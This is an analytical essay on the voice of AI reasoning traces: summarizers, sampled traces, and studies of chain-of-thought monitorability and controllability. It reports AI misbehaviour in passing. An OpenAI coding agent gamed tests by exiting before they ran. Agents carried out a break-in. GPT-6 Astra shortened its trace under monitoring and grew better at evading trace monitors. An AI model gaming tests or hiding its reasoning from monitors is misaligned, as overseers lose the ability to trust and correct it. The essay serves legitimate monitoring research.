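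OpenAI wanted to avoid training o1's raw traces against disallowed content. Such training affects voice as well as safety, so a summarizer that has had it could turn a crude or hostile trace into a polite summary.

OpenAI also reported that its summarizer for o3 and o4-mini scored 0.95 on a standard test of whether the summaries broke the company's content policy, where 1 would mean no violations. The test measures safety, not accuracy, so a summarizer that wrote "I'm thinking carefully about this" for every trace would get a perfect score.

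None of the three companies appears to have published its current summarizers' instructions or how often those summarizers misstate a trace. The companies don't name the summarizer models either, apart from OpenAI's mention of o3-mini. Anthropic's notes for customers of Amazon's cloud service warn that the summarizer's prompt "is subject to change". A researcher who found that Claude's summaries had become friendlier between March and June couldn't tell whether Claude or only the prompt had changed.

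### The voice of published samples

The samples that developers and users have published do not consistently sound like the assistant thinking aloud, though many summaries do. A reader might take those summaries as evidence that the assistant persona does the thinking.

Gemini's summaries have the most recognizable style. In Ji_LingXuan's thread on Google's forum, users who had just lost access to the raw thoughts complained about sentences that began "I'm now" or "I'm analyzing". One wrote that all the displayed thinking had become a variation of "I started working on this" or "I am completing this task", and another called the summaries infantilizing. A third user remembered the raw thoughts as going through phases such as "identifying the core question" and "evaluating information", without the "I".

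The contrast suggests that the chatty first person came from the summarizer. This evidence is weak because nobody quoted a raw trace next to its own summary, and a few phase labels aren't a whole trace. The word "now" may also come from how Google delivers the text. A summarizer that has to report on unfinished work every few seconds will tend to write in the present tense, whatever the tense of the trace.

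OpenAI's sample summary about the capital of France is also in the first person, with "I" in three of its four sentences. The answer, "The capital of France is Paris", has no "I", so the summary sounds more like a person than the answer does. But the summary also calls the user "the user", which the assistant would be unlikely to do when talking to that user. A reader could use it to argue for either view of who is thinking.

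Anthropic's two samples of the divisor question are more awkward still, because the first person changes places between the summary and the answer.

| Delivery | How the summary opens | How the answer opens |
|---|---|---|
| Complete response | "Use Euclidean algorithm" | A heading, then "I'll use the Euclidean algorithm" |
| Streamed in pieces | "I need to find the GCD" | "The greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 is 21" |

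A reader who saw only the first row might conclude that Claude reasons impersonally and adopts its persona when it answers. The second row would support the opposite conclusion. Yet both summaries show the same three divisions between the opening and the result, apart from the symbol for multiplication. If these are real outputs and not tidied samples, the content was stable while the voice varied.

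An "I" in a summary can have several origins. The summarizer may have copied it from the trace, or its instructions may ask for the first person. The summarizer is also probably a chat model that its developer trained to speak as an assistant, so it may use the first person by default. In that case, the summary would be in a persona's voice, but the persona would be the summarizer's.

Shortening also changes a text's voice. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, found the hidden reasoning qualitatively more detailed than the summaries customers see. A summarizer would probably omit a "hmm", a "wait" or a third attempt at the same step, although these are some of the clearest marks of how a trace is written. It might keep the conclusion of a long passage of doubt but none of the words that expressed the doubt.

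### Notes written for the person watching

When some recent Claude models work as agents, part of the text that looks like reasoning is actually progress updates. The model can write these between tool calls to tell the person watching what it has just found and what it is about to do.

In Anthropic's example, a user asks why a login test fails after an hour. Before editing a file, the model writes, "Confirmed the retry path never refreshes the expired token." The model writes at most one such note before each tool call and can skip it. Seven models write these notes, but they do so less often at higher effort settings and in long chains of tool calls.

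The API returns each note as a thinking block, the same container that it uses for reasoning. What the customer can read depends on the display setting:

| Display setting | Reasoning | Progress updates |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted, the default on these models | Empty | Empty |
| Updates, still in testing | Empty | Readable |
| Summarized | Readable | Readable, with nothing to tell them from reasoning |

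A customer who asks for summaries therefore gets reasoning summaries and progress updates in one stream, and the updates were written for a reader. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a task produces 10 reasoning summaries and 6 progress updates. If 2 of the summaries and all 6 updates sound as if they address somebody, a researcher who can't separate them will count 8 out of 16, or 50%, when the true figure for the reasoning summaries is 20%.

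Removing every conversational-sounding sentence wouldn't solve the problem. Anthropic's sample note about the login test has no "I" or "you" and reads like a line from a lab notebook. An example of reasoning on the same documentation page begins "Let me break this down", which sounds much more like someone talking to an audience.

The notes customers see aren't in the model's exact words either. Each is a summary, normally a sentence or two, while the model gets its full note back when the conversation continues. If a response stops early, the last block may contain a fixed notice that this part of the response was interrupted. Anyone counting words in these blocks would have to remove that notice by hand.

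A researcher could partly get around the mixture by running the same task several times under the "updates" setting to get an idea of what the notes sound like, though these wouldn't be the notes from the summarized run. It would be simpler to ask questions that need no tools, because progress updates appear only around tool calls. That would be enough to study everyday conversation, but it leaves out agents, whose reasoning evaluators read most often.

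OpenAI separates the two more clearly. Its models also write short messages before tool calls, but the API returns them as assistant messages labeled "commentary" and labels the final answer separately. Customers can still lose the distinction if their programs drop the labels.

### From the summary back to the trace

A summary depends on the raw trace, T, and on the summarizer's own habits, R. The habits include its training, its instructions and whatever chance enters into its choice of words. In symbols, the summary S is

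S = g(T, R)

Let V be the voice that a researcher wants to know about, and suppose for simplicity that a model's traces are either persona-like or impersonal. The voice can affect the summary only by way of the trace, because the trace is all that the summarizer has to go on. This gives a chain:

V → T → S

A theorem called the data-processing inequality applies to any chain of this form:

I(V; S) ≤ I(V; T)

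Here I is mutual information, the average amount by which reading one thing reduces uncertainty about the other, measured in bits. By the theorem, a reader can't learn more about the trace's voice from a summary than from the trace itself, just as a reader can't learn more about a letter's style from a translation than from the original. The two sides are equal only if the summary preserves all the information in the trace about its voice.

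The chain requires that the summarizer's habits not vary with the voice of the traces. A developer might break this condition by introducing a friendlier summarizer together with a friendlier reasoning model. The change in summaries would then be a clue to the change in traces only to a reader who already knew that the summarizer and the model had changed together.

The inequality sets a ceiling and leaves open how far below it a real summary falls. An example with invented numbers shows how large the loss can be. Suppose that a raw trace contains persona markers, such as a friendly "I", with probability 0.9 if the model's reasoning is persona-like and 0.2 if it is impersonal. Someone who starts with even odds and finds the markers in a raw trace should update to

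P(persona-like | markers) = 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2) ≈ 0.82

Now suppose that the summary contains such markers with probability 0.95 in the first case and 0.90 in the second, because the summarizer nearly always writes in a friendly first person. Finding them in a summary gives

P(persona-like | markers) = 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 0.51

| Invented example | Markers appear if persona-like | Markers appear if impersonal | Belief in "persona-like" after finding markers | After finding none |
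|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw trace | 90% | 20% | 82% | 11% |
| Summary | 95% | 90% | 51% | 33% |

The summary shows persona markers more often than the trace in both cases, which makes it worse evidence. Under these numbers, an impersonal summary is more informative than a friendly one because it lowers the probability that the trace is in the persona's voice from 50% to 33%. However, only 7.5% of summaries are impersonal. Averaged over all outcomes, the markers in a raw trace give about 0.40 bits of information about the voice, compared with about 0.007 for those in a summary.

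The figures for the summary follow from how the summarizer treats the two kinds of trace. Let p be the share of traces with markers, a the chance that the summarizer writes markers when the trace has them, and b the chance that it writes them when the trace has none. The share of summaries with markers is then

r = a × p + b × (1 − p)

With a = 0.957 and b = 0.886, r is 0.95 when p is 0.9 and 0.90 when p is 0.2. The 70-point gap between the two kinds of reasoning shrinks to 5 points because the summarizer multiplies it by a − b, which is 0.071.

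*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) applies similar reasoning to safety monitors. Its chain runs from the prompt to the trace to the model's final answer or action. A monitor can benefit from the trace only if the trace carries information about the output that the prompt doesn't already give. The paper calls the improvement over reading the prompt alone the "uplift". In the invented example, guessing the voice without any text would be right 50% of the time, the best guess from one raw trace 85%, and the best guess from one summary 52.5%, so summarizing cuts the uplift from 35 percentage points to 2.5.

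The paper also distinguishes ideal monitors from practical ones, whose capacity is limited. This is a fair point in favour of summaries, because a person may well learn more about a model's plan from a good paragraph than from 20,000 tokens of notes. The point is weaker for voice, because a short program can count every "I" in all 20,000 tokens.

Some features of a trace probably survive summarizing better than pronouns do. If a summary mentions that the model considered how to break bad news gently, that consideration may well appear in the trace too. It would be a clue to the values in the reasoning and perhaps to the persona, but not to the grammar or tone. The clue is only as reliable as the summarizer, whose error rates are unpublished.

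An odd detail can be stronger evidence than a typical one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a clipped abbreviation appears in 2% of summaries of traces full of shorthand, but in only 0.05% of other summaries. Seeing it once would then raise the probability that the trace is full of shorthand from 50% to about 98%. Strange wording in a summary therefore deserves more attention than fluent first-person prose, provided that the summarizer doesn't often produce the same strangeness on its own.

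### How two studies treated summaries

In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) decided that summaries don't count as reasoning to be graded. They gave GPT-5.4 the facts of recent freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights and asked it to write a legal assessment and predict whether the Court had found a violation. Three senior law students and three language models then graded the written assessments.

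The researchers also had OpenAI's summaries of the hidden reasoning but did not grade them. They described a summary as "at most a compressed, possibly unfaithful digest" and concluded that there was "nothing reliable to score". They added that the limit was in what OpenAI disclosed, and that the model did reason a great deal, as the bills confirmed.

Many of the summaries were also empty, and the share varied with the prompt:

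| What the prompt contained | Average hidden reasoning, in tokens | Empty summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions | 1,709 | 50% |
| An expert's step-by-step method | 2,016 | 20% |
| A method that the model drew from the Court's official guide | 3,550 | 7% |

The summaries went missing less often where the model reasoned for longer. Three settings are too few to establish a rule, and the last one also used a higher effort level. But if the pattern holds more widely, the summaries that do arrive will overrepresent long traces. If a model also writes differently in a quick note than in a long investigation, a researcher would have a biased sample of its voice, even before the summarizer changed any wording.

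The other study, *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), separated full traces from summaries differently. It graded the reasoning of 17 models on medical cases, using an adapted version of R-IDEA, a rubric for the quality of clinical reasoning. It excluded the GPT-5 and Gemini models because they gave only summaries, but included Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as models with full thinking traces. The two Claude models ranked first and third, with average scores of 9.58 and 9.35.

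According to Anthropic's current documentation, both return only summaries, although its earlier accounts leave some doubt about short traces from 2025. The graded text may therefore have been written partly by a summarizer, while the open-weight models were scored on their own text.

Claude may have reasoned best. A summarizer could also have raised its score by organizing the case, or lowered it by cutting alternative diagnoses that would have earned points. The scores don't show which of these happened, and the rubric is an imperfect guide to accuracy. The larger gpt-oss model scored 8.90 for its reasoning, but its accuracy was below the median, at 56.4%. Specialists who tried to exclude summaries may still have included some, so casual readers of a screenshot are unlikely to identify summaries more reliably.

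### The missing calibration

An experiment could measure how much of a trace's voice a summarizer keeps. It would need traces whose voice is already known, and open-weight models can supply plenty, including pairs such as R1-Zero and R1 that differ in their use of "I". The steps would be:

1. Collect several hundred raw traces from such models on the same everyday questions.
2. Count the features of interest in each trace, such as "I", "the user" and hedges.
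3. Run the summarizer of a closed service on all of them, with its usual instructions.
4. Count the same features in the summaries, and work out a and b for each feature.

With a and b in hand, a researcher could work backwards from the summaries of a closed model to its hidden traces. Solving the earlier equation for p gives

p = (r − b) / (a − b)

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. If 93% of a closed model's summaries contained persona markers, the invented values a = 0.957 and b = 0.886 would imply that about 62% of its traces contain them. If b were 0.92 instead, the estimate would be 27%. Because an error of about three points in b more than halves the estimate, the calibration would have to be large and careful.

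Calibration would be worth the trouble, because many weak clues can add up. If persona-like reasoning produced markers in 95% of summaries and impersonal reasoning in 90%, about 380 of 400 summaries would have markers in the first case and 360 in the second. Chance would seldom shift either count by more than 12, so a researcher could usually tell the two apart. Without calibration, the researcher wouldn't know which counts to expect, and collecting more summaries wouldn't help. If the instructions require the first person every time, both rates are 100% for the word "I", so its presence carries no information about the trace's voice.

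Outsiders can't carry out the third step. The three companies run their summarizers on their own models' reasoning, and their documentation describes no way to submit other text. Outsiders also can't rebuild a summarizer without its prompt, even where OpenAI has named the model. Any result would hold only until the company changed that prompt.

A researcher could instead write several plausible sets of instructions, give them to an ordinary chat model along with open traces, and see how much the voice of the summaries changes. Large changes would confirm that the instructions matter, but wouldn't give the values of a and b for Claude or Gemini.

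Long Claude 4 traces that people saved in 2025 might be more useful, because they probably begin in the model's own words and continue as a summary. Comparing the two parts would at least involve the right summarizer. However, the model usually restates the question at the start of a trace and works on it later, so some of the difference in style would come from content. The samples also have no mark where the summary begins.

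A third possibility is to tell a closed model to think without using "I" and see whether the summaries change. If they don't, the model may have ignored the instruction or the summarizer may have put the "I" back, and only someone with the raw trace could tell which.

A developer could do the whole calibration quickly. OpenAI has a summarizer, and anyone can already read the raw traces of its gpt-oss models, so it could publish a and b for a dozen features without revealing hidden reasoning. Anthropic could use the Claude 3.7 Sonnet traces it showed publicly in 2025.

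## What the readable raw traces show about voice

The small stock of readable raw text consists of the Claude 3.7 Sonnet traces that people saved in 2025, excerpts that OpenAI has published from its closed models, and whatever people generate with open-weight models. The voice varies from text with "I" in nearly every sentence to text with hardly any grammatical subjects.

### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the pelican speech

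When Anthropic released this model, it warned that the thinking, which had no character training, would seem "more detached" than the answers. A sample published the next day only partly matches that description.

Willison (2025), in *Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking and long output, llm-anthropic 0.14*, asked the model to write a speech about pelicans for Congress and printed the roughly 130-word trace. It opens with "I'm being asked to write a speech about pelicans". Every sentence contains "I" except a list of six things the speech should do. The model also hedges often, using "perhaps" twice and "seems", "might", "likely" and "plausibly" once each.

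So a model can write its trace in the first person even if its developer did no character training on traces. But the passage sounds detached, much as a consultant's planning note might. It has no greeting or warmth, and the phrase "I'm being asked" avoids any mention of the person who wanted the speech, even as "the user".

The answer to the pelican request was a speech for somebody else to deliver, so Claude's usual manner would hardly show there either. That makes the request a weak test of the persona. One trace also isn't enough to refute Anthropic's statement, which was about the model's thinking in general.

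The persona could influence the trace even without character training on the trace. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, reports OpenAI's experiment with penalized thoughts and points out that a model uses the same parameters for its trace and its answer. Training the answers to obey usage policies might therefore affect the trace too. Character training could have the same effect, so the "I" in the pelican trace may come partly from the persona.

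Anthropic's remark was about one model and may not apply to later ones. Anthropic accidentally exposed some traces to the reward function, but outsiders can't read the later models' raw traces to see whether this affected their style.

### Clipped notes from OpenAI's models

The o1-preview traces that OpenAI published in September 2024 came from difficult problems it had chosen, where an assistant has little occasion to be personal. The excerpts in Baker and colleagues' paper have the same limitation because they come from programming tasks. The model that produced these excerpts is in the same family as o1 and o3-mini, and they sound very different from the pelican trace.

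In one excerpt, the agent had to complete code so that it would pass a set of tests. It wrote "Hard to implement entire reader", then found that it could make the program exit before the tests ran. It commented, "This is unnatural but tests might pass". In another, it repeatedly failed to write a correct solution, then wrote "Let's hack".

The first of these lines has no subject, main verb or article. In the style of the pelican trace, it might have been "I think it would be hard to implement the entire reader", which has more than twice as many words. Saving tokens is a plausible reason for the clipped style. Baker and colleagues discuss penalizing long traces to make models cheaper to run, but they don't say that this model's training included such a penalty.

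Their paper also contains a rare example of a raw trace that includes the assistant's name. The researchers had built a monitor to find signs that the model knew it was in training. The monitor flagged a few hundred samples, most of them false alarms. Its first version often flagged lines such as "As chatgpt, I need to..."

The line shows that the persona's name can appear in a trace, but not who is thinking. Someone who thinks the persona does the reasoning could read it as the assistant considering its duties, but it could also be like an actor's note that says "As Hamlet, I need to hesitate here", written by someone who isn't Hamlet. The name may also have come from the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before a conversation. The researchers told their monitor to ignore the phrase "as an AI model" for that reason.

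Readers also have to separate the model's words from the editors'. Baker and colleagues mix direct quotations with summaries of the agent's work, mark the two in different colours, hide variable names and put some phrases in bold. Only the direct quotations are evidence of voice, and because of the added bold, they don't show how the model itself used bold type.

Anyone with suitable hardware can collect thousands of real traces from gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, instead of relying on excerpts. OpenAI's guide to handling the model's raw traces includes one short example, "The user asked me to think", which uses both "the user" and "me". The summary beside it is titled "Calculating volume of gold for Pluto layer" and has no pronoun in the words shown. The two don't seem to be about the same request, so they are probably placeholders.

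### How DeepSeek gave R1 its first person

R1-Zero used "I" as well as "we", though less often than R1 did. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) includes a passage in which an intermediate version of R1-Zero interrupts its work on an equation with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." A few lines later it writes "We started with the equation", and then "Next, I could square both sides again".

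Even R1-Zero was given some hint of a character. Every training question came inside a template that described a conversation between a User and an Assistant, in which the Assistant "first thinks about the reasoning process in the mind" and then answers. Guo and colleagues wanted the template to fix only the structure of the output, but it also presented the thinking as the Assistant's. Comparing this template with one that mentions no Assistant would show whether that affected the voice.

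For R1, DeepSeek went much further. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* describes how the company made the "cold start" data, a small set of examples on which it fine-tuned the model before reinforcement learning:

1. R1-Zero wrote several traces for each of thousands of problems, and DeepSeek kept those with a right answer and a readable format.
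2. Human annotators rewrote traces in "a more natural, human conversational style".
3. A language model used the annotators' versions as examples and rewrote further traces in the same style.
4. People checked the results.

The rewritten traces were in the first person throughout. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* noted that the exact composition of the cold-start data was unknown, so outsiders can't compare R1's rate of "I" with the rate in that data.

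DeepSeek also shaped the written solutions that follow the traces, but made them more formal. Its prompt for producing them included the instruction "Avoid colloquial language" and ruled out phrases such as "thought process". The contrast between R1's chatty thinking and its formal answers therefore reflects two of DeepSeek's decisions.

An example from R1's later training data is chatty. An intermediate version of the model wrote it while minimizing a sum of square roots. It begins "Alright, so I'm trying to solve this problem" and continues "Hmm, okay, let me break this down". Excluding formulas, its first 100 or so words contain "I" three times, about the same rate as in the pelican trace. The interjections, rather than the pronouns, make it sound like someone talking.

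DeepSeek shaped more than the pronouns in its examples for everyday requests. About 200,000 of the 800,000 examples in R1's second round of fine-tuning covered tasks such as writing, factual questions and translation. For some of these, DeepSeek asked its ordinary chat model, DeepSeek-V3, to write the thinking in short paragraphs, with a conversational tone and no formatting. The most important instruction was to start from who the users were and what they needed, including needs they hadn't stated.

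Suppose someone asks R1 for a toast at a brother's wedding, and the model begins its trace by considering whether the person is nervous about speaking. DeepSeek requested this kind of opening and trained the model on examples of it, so the apparent consideration isn't evidence that the model came to think that way without being taught. It may still improve the toast, and DeepSeek says such traces helped the model interpret requests more precisely.

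DeepSeek attributes the vivid patterns in the traces primarily to "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics" and warns readers not to take them as signs of human-like intelligence. Even a raw trace, then, can have a style that its developer designed for readers.

The cold start came with a temporary drop in mathematical ability. The first version of R1 trained after it scored 59.0% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 77.9% for R1-Zero. On a standard test of following instructions, it scored 71.7%, compared with R1-Zero's 46.6%. Guo and colleagues attribute the drop in mathematics to the small size of the cold-start dataset. The finished R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME. These scores don't separate the effect of the new examples' style from the effects of everything else in them.

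R1's style rules don't necessarily apply to later DeepSeek models either. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes how DeepSeek used prompts to combine reasoning with tool use. In one set of instructions, DeepSeek told the model to reason before its final answer and mark off the reasoning. In another, it told the model to make several tool calls within the reasoning. DeepSeek's description of this step covers where to put the reasoning but doesn't address its style.

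The specimens so far compare as follows.

| Specimen | Words for the writer | The person who asked | Other marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, planning a speech | "I" | Missing | Full sentences, a list, frequent hedges |
| OpenAI's programming agent | Often none; "let's"; "As chatgpt, I" | Missing from the quoted lines | Dropped verbs and articles |
| R1-Zero, solving an equation | "we" and "I" | Missing | "Wait, wait. Wait." |
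| An intermediate R1, minimizing a sum | "I" and "me" | Missing | "Alright", "Hmm, okay" |
| gpt-oss, in documentation | "me" | "the user" | Too short to judge |

Most of these traces don't mention the person who asked, probably because tasks like solving an equation give the model little reason to.

### What researchers have counted

A few studies have measured the wording of traces on a larger scale. *Understanding Aha Moments* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared four small models distilled from R1 with four ordinary chat models from the same families, at sizes from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. It tested them on logic puzzles about liars and truth-tellers and on arithmetic puzzles with a target number to reach. It used 100 questions at each level of difficulty and counted how often each word opened a sentence.

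The distilled models often began sentences with "Wait", "Alright", "Hmm" or "Okay", while the chat models more often used openings such as "First", "Determine" and "According". The distilled models also used "I" rather than "we" more often than the chat models did. These differences held for all four pairs, so even the smallest distilled model sounded conversational. The human-like tone reportedly grew stronger on harder problems.

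Yang and colleagues suggest that the preference for "I" indicates greater self-awareness. A simpler explanation is available in how the models were trained, since DeepSeek trained R1 to write in the first person and the small models learned from R1's output. The study may have measured how well a style passes from a teacher model to its students. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, Subbarao Kambhampati, the professor who disputed the value of Gemini's raw thoughts, complains more broadly that people have read too much human thinking into these outputs.

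The comparison also sets the distilled models' traces against the chat models' answers. The distilled models' own answers sound more like the chat models. In one of the paper's examples, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's trace includes "Okay, so I need to find" and "Hmm, alright, let me think", but its solution begins with "we use the binomial theorem". Its trace is more personal than its answer, which is the reverse of what Anthropic described for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

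The tone doesn't seem necessary for the reasoning, either. Yang and colleagues mention another group's attempt to reproduce R1-Zero's training, in which the model learned complex self-correction without ever writing that it had an "aha moment". If a model can correct itself without the human-like tone, the tone is poor evidence of how the reasoning works.

The word "you" in a trace can mean "anyone" rather than the user. The intermediate R1's trace uses it this way in "when you have a sum of square roots like this" and, in the next sentence, "where you have to break up a path". A program that counted every "you" as an address to the user would wrongly count both.

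#### Telling models apart by their traces

Chen, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are*, tested whether traces reveal which model wrote them. They collected 24,444 traces from 12 open-weight models on science, mathematics and programming questions. For each pair of models, another language model read two traces on the same question and listed how they differed. It then looked for these features in other traces, and a statistical classifier learned how much weight to give each one:

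P(model A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ))

Here each x records whether, or how often, a feature appears in the trace, each w is that feature's weight, and b is a constant. With b at 0, a single feature of weight 1.4 would raise the probability from 50% to about 80%. When the classifier misclassified a trace, the language model looked for more features. The researchers gave the models code names, such as "Omelet", so that the language model couldn't rely on prior knowledge of them.

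The method identified the right model 80% to 100% of the time when the two differed substantially in size, family or specialty. For the smallest and largest Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 32 billion parameters, accuracy was 80% to 93%, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was lower when the models were closer in size or built on the same base model.

Most of the differences Chen and colleagues describe are in how the models work through problems. Small Qwen3 models went in circles and kept switching hypotheses, while the largest more reliably recalled relevant knowledge. A model specialized in code sometimes wrote Python functions to solve mathematics problems. These habits aren't quite voice in the sense of pronouns and register, but they are a reason not to treat "the voice of reasoning models" as one thing, since even models in the same family have recognizably different habits.

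#### Pronouns and assigned roles

*Two-Faced Social Agents* (Suresh, 2025) found that the role a model plays can affect its pronouns. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each answered 28 math questions from the SAT, an American college entrance test. Each model answered every question as 15 characters of different social and economic standing, in three test situations, for a total of 1,260 answers per model.

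Claude used fewer first-person pronouns when it played high-status characters (correlation −0.532). Most other correlations between features were weak, around 0.1 to 0.2. Hedging did not differ significantly with status.

The texts were probably worked solutions in the models' answers, since outsiders had no access to GPT-5's raw traces, so Suresh's result doesn't measure trace voice. But if a change of role can shift the rate of "I" in a mathematics solution, a study comparing the voice of two models' traces should give both models the same instructions.

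### Traces that are hard to read

DeepSeek suspects that R1-Zero mixed Chinese and English because its base model's training data was mostly in those two languages. Yang and colleagues also found language mixing in small models, occasionally with emojis. They class this as "reasoning collapse", along with cases where a model repeats the same words or the same line of argument until it runs out of space. Collapse became more common as the puzzles got harder.

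Such text is hard to read because something has gone wrong, but a trace can also be hard to read when the model is working well. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had to mark places where they weren't sure what an agent meant, although the agents had carried out a complicated break-in. METR mentioned "non-standard language" in GPT-5's traces. The clipped style of OpenAI's programming agent is a mild case, since a reader can easily supply the missing words.

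Developers sometimes remove such text from training data. For R1's second round of fine-tuning, DeepSeek discarded traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code because they were chaotic and difficult to read. R1's traces are therefore readable partly because of selection. DeepSeek acknowledged that R1-Zero's raw reasoning might have potential "beyond the limitations of current human priors", so it knew that tidying the traces could lose some of that potential.

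### Asking a model to change its trace

If users could easily change the style of a trace, its voice might reveal more about the prompt than about the model. In 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* examined whether models follow instructions about their traces. It used more than 13,000 tasks built from five existing tests, including tests of science, tool use and programming. Each task paired a problem with an instruction, such as to think entirely in lowercase, avoid certain words or add a given word to every sentence. The score was the share of traces that complied.

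All 13 models did badly, with frontier models scoring between 0.1% and 15.4%. Models often stated in the trace that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. Larger open-weight models did somewhat better than smaller ones, but longer reasoning reduced compliance. The score of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning on mathematics. Telling models that someone was monitoring their traces raised compliance slightly.

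OpenAI wanted to know whether a model could disguise a bad intention, and it acknowledges that following harmless style instructions is only a proxy for that. The instructions test control over voice more directly, because lowercase and repeated words are matters of style. The low scores suggest that the style of these models' traces came mostly from training and the task, and that an ordinary user could do little to change it. Pronouns may be easier to control than lowercase, though, since OpenAI found that models control some features better than others.

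### GPT-6 Astra

That result did not last long. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, has a chapter of more than 25 pages on monitorability. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* gives its figures for traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens:

| Model | Traces that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
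| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

According to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana* (2026), OpenAI also acknowledges in the card that Astra is substantially less monitorable than earlier models. In one evaluation, Astra wrote a shorter trace just because OpenAI told it that the trace was being monitored. Financial Express adds that some successful simulated attacks at the highest reasoning settings had only tool calls and no trace.

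If the model leaves traces empty mainly in certain situations, such as attacks, the remaining text will give a lopsided picture of how it thinks. A model that shortens its trace in response to signs that someone is reading might also change its wording, but this is a guess, because the reported figures cover length and compliance, not tone.

Putting "think in a friendly first person" in the system prompt would probably have had little effect on GPT-5.5 Thinking's traces, but given the jump in compliance, it might well work with Astra. Anyone reading a friendly trace from such a model would want to see the instructions before attributing the tone to the model's persona.

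The cause of the change is disputed. According to Infobae, the technology news site The Information reported that Astra was developed partly with a technique that raises ability but hides reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist called the report confused but gave no details. Reinforcement learning may have contributed, since OpenAI later found that it can make traces more controllable. The earlier test on OLMo-3 suggested the opposite, but it covered one small model trained on mathematics, so the result may not extend to larger models with broader training.

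thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that, in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra is better at evading trace monitoring than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra.

### Open models as stand-ins for closed ones

Outsiders can't read the raw traces of current closed models, so they might study open ones and assume that the results carry over. There is some basis for this, because developers of both kinds start from models trained on human text and then reward right answers. Baker and colleagues argue that, for that reason, the most useful traces are likely to be in human language. Words such as "wait" and "let's" could easily turn up in the traces of both kinds of model.

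Beyond such common features, the case for applying findings from open models to closed ones is weak. R1's use of "I" came from decisions made at one company. Chen and colleagues could tell apart most of the open models they studied, and found that models with the same base resembled each other more. The published comparisons include no open-weight model from the same line of reasoning models as Claude or Gemini. OpenAI's gpt-oss is a better guide to OpenAI's closed models because the same company trained it, but those models changed a great deal between GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-6 Astra, so a finding about gpt-oss may no longer hold for them.

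Possible copying from OpenAI's models further complicates the comparison. DeepSeek says it trained R1's base model on ordinary web pages and books. Some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from them indirectly. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek said R1's success did not depend on training with rivals' output. Both statements can be true, since a model can pick up a manner of writing from web text without getting its abilities from that text.

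That route would mostly have passed on the style of answers, because OpenAI had hidden o1's raw traces from the public. If R1's trace ever sounds like ChatGPT, the resemblance may come from ChatGPT's answers and reveal nothing about how OpenAI's models think. Later open models could be different if any of their developers did extract hidden traces, as OpenAI and Anthropic allege. A model trained on stolen traces would be a good guide to their style, but outsiders couldn't check any resemblance against the originals.

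### Which claims about voice survive

A single genuine trace can refute a claim that models always or never do something, but testing a claim about what they usually do requires a representative sample.

| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Raw traces never use the first person | False | The pelican trace and R1's traces use it |
| Raw traces always sound like the assistant | False | "Hard to implement entire reader" |
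| A first-person trace shows that the persona is reasoning | Unsupported | DeepSeek trained R1's first person for its users' sake |
| Models have recognizable habits in their traces | Well supported for open models | Classifiers told many pairs apart, mostly by method |
| Claude's thinking is more detached than its answers | Credible for Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic read both, but published no counts |
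| Current Claude and GPT models think in the assistant's voice | Open | No representative public sample exists |

Among the documented cases, R1-Zero comes closest to showing how a model thinks when nobody has styled its trace. Its writing is neither purely mechanical nor much like an assistant's. It uses "we" more than "I", interrupts itself with "wait" and sometimes switches between two languages. But its training still had some assistant influence, because it learned from web pages that included assistants' answers, and its prompt template attributed the thinking to an Assistant.
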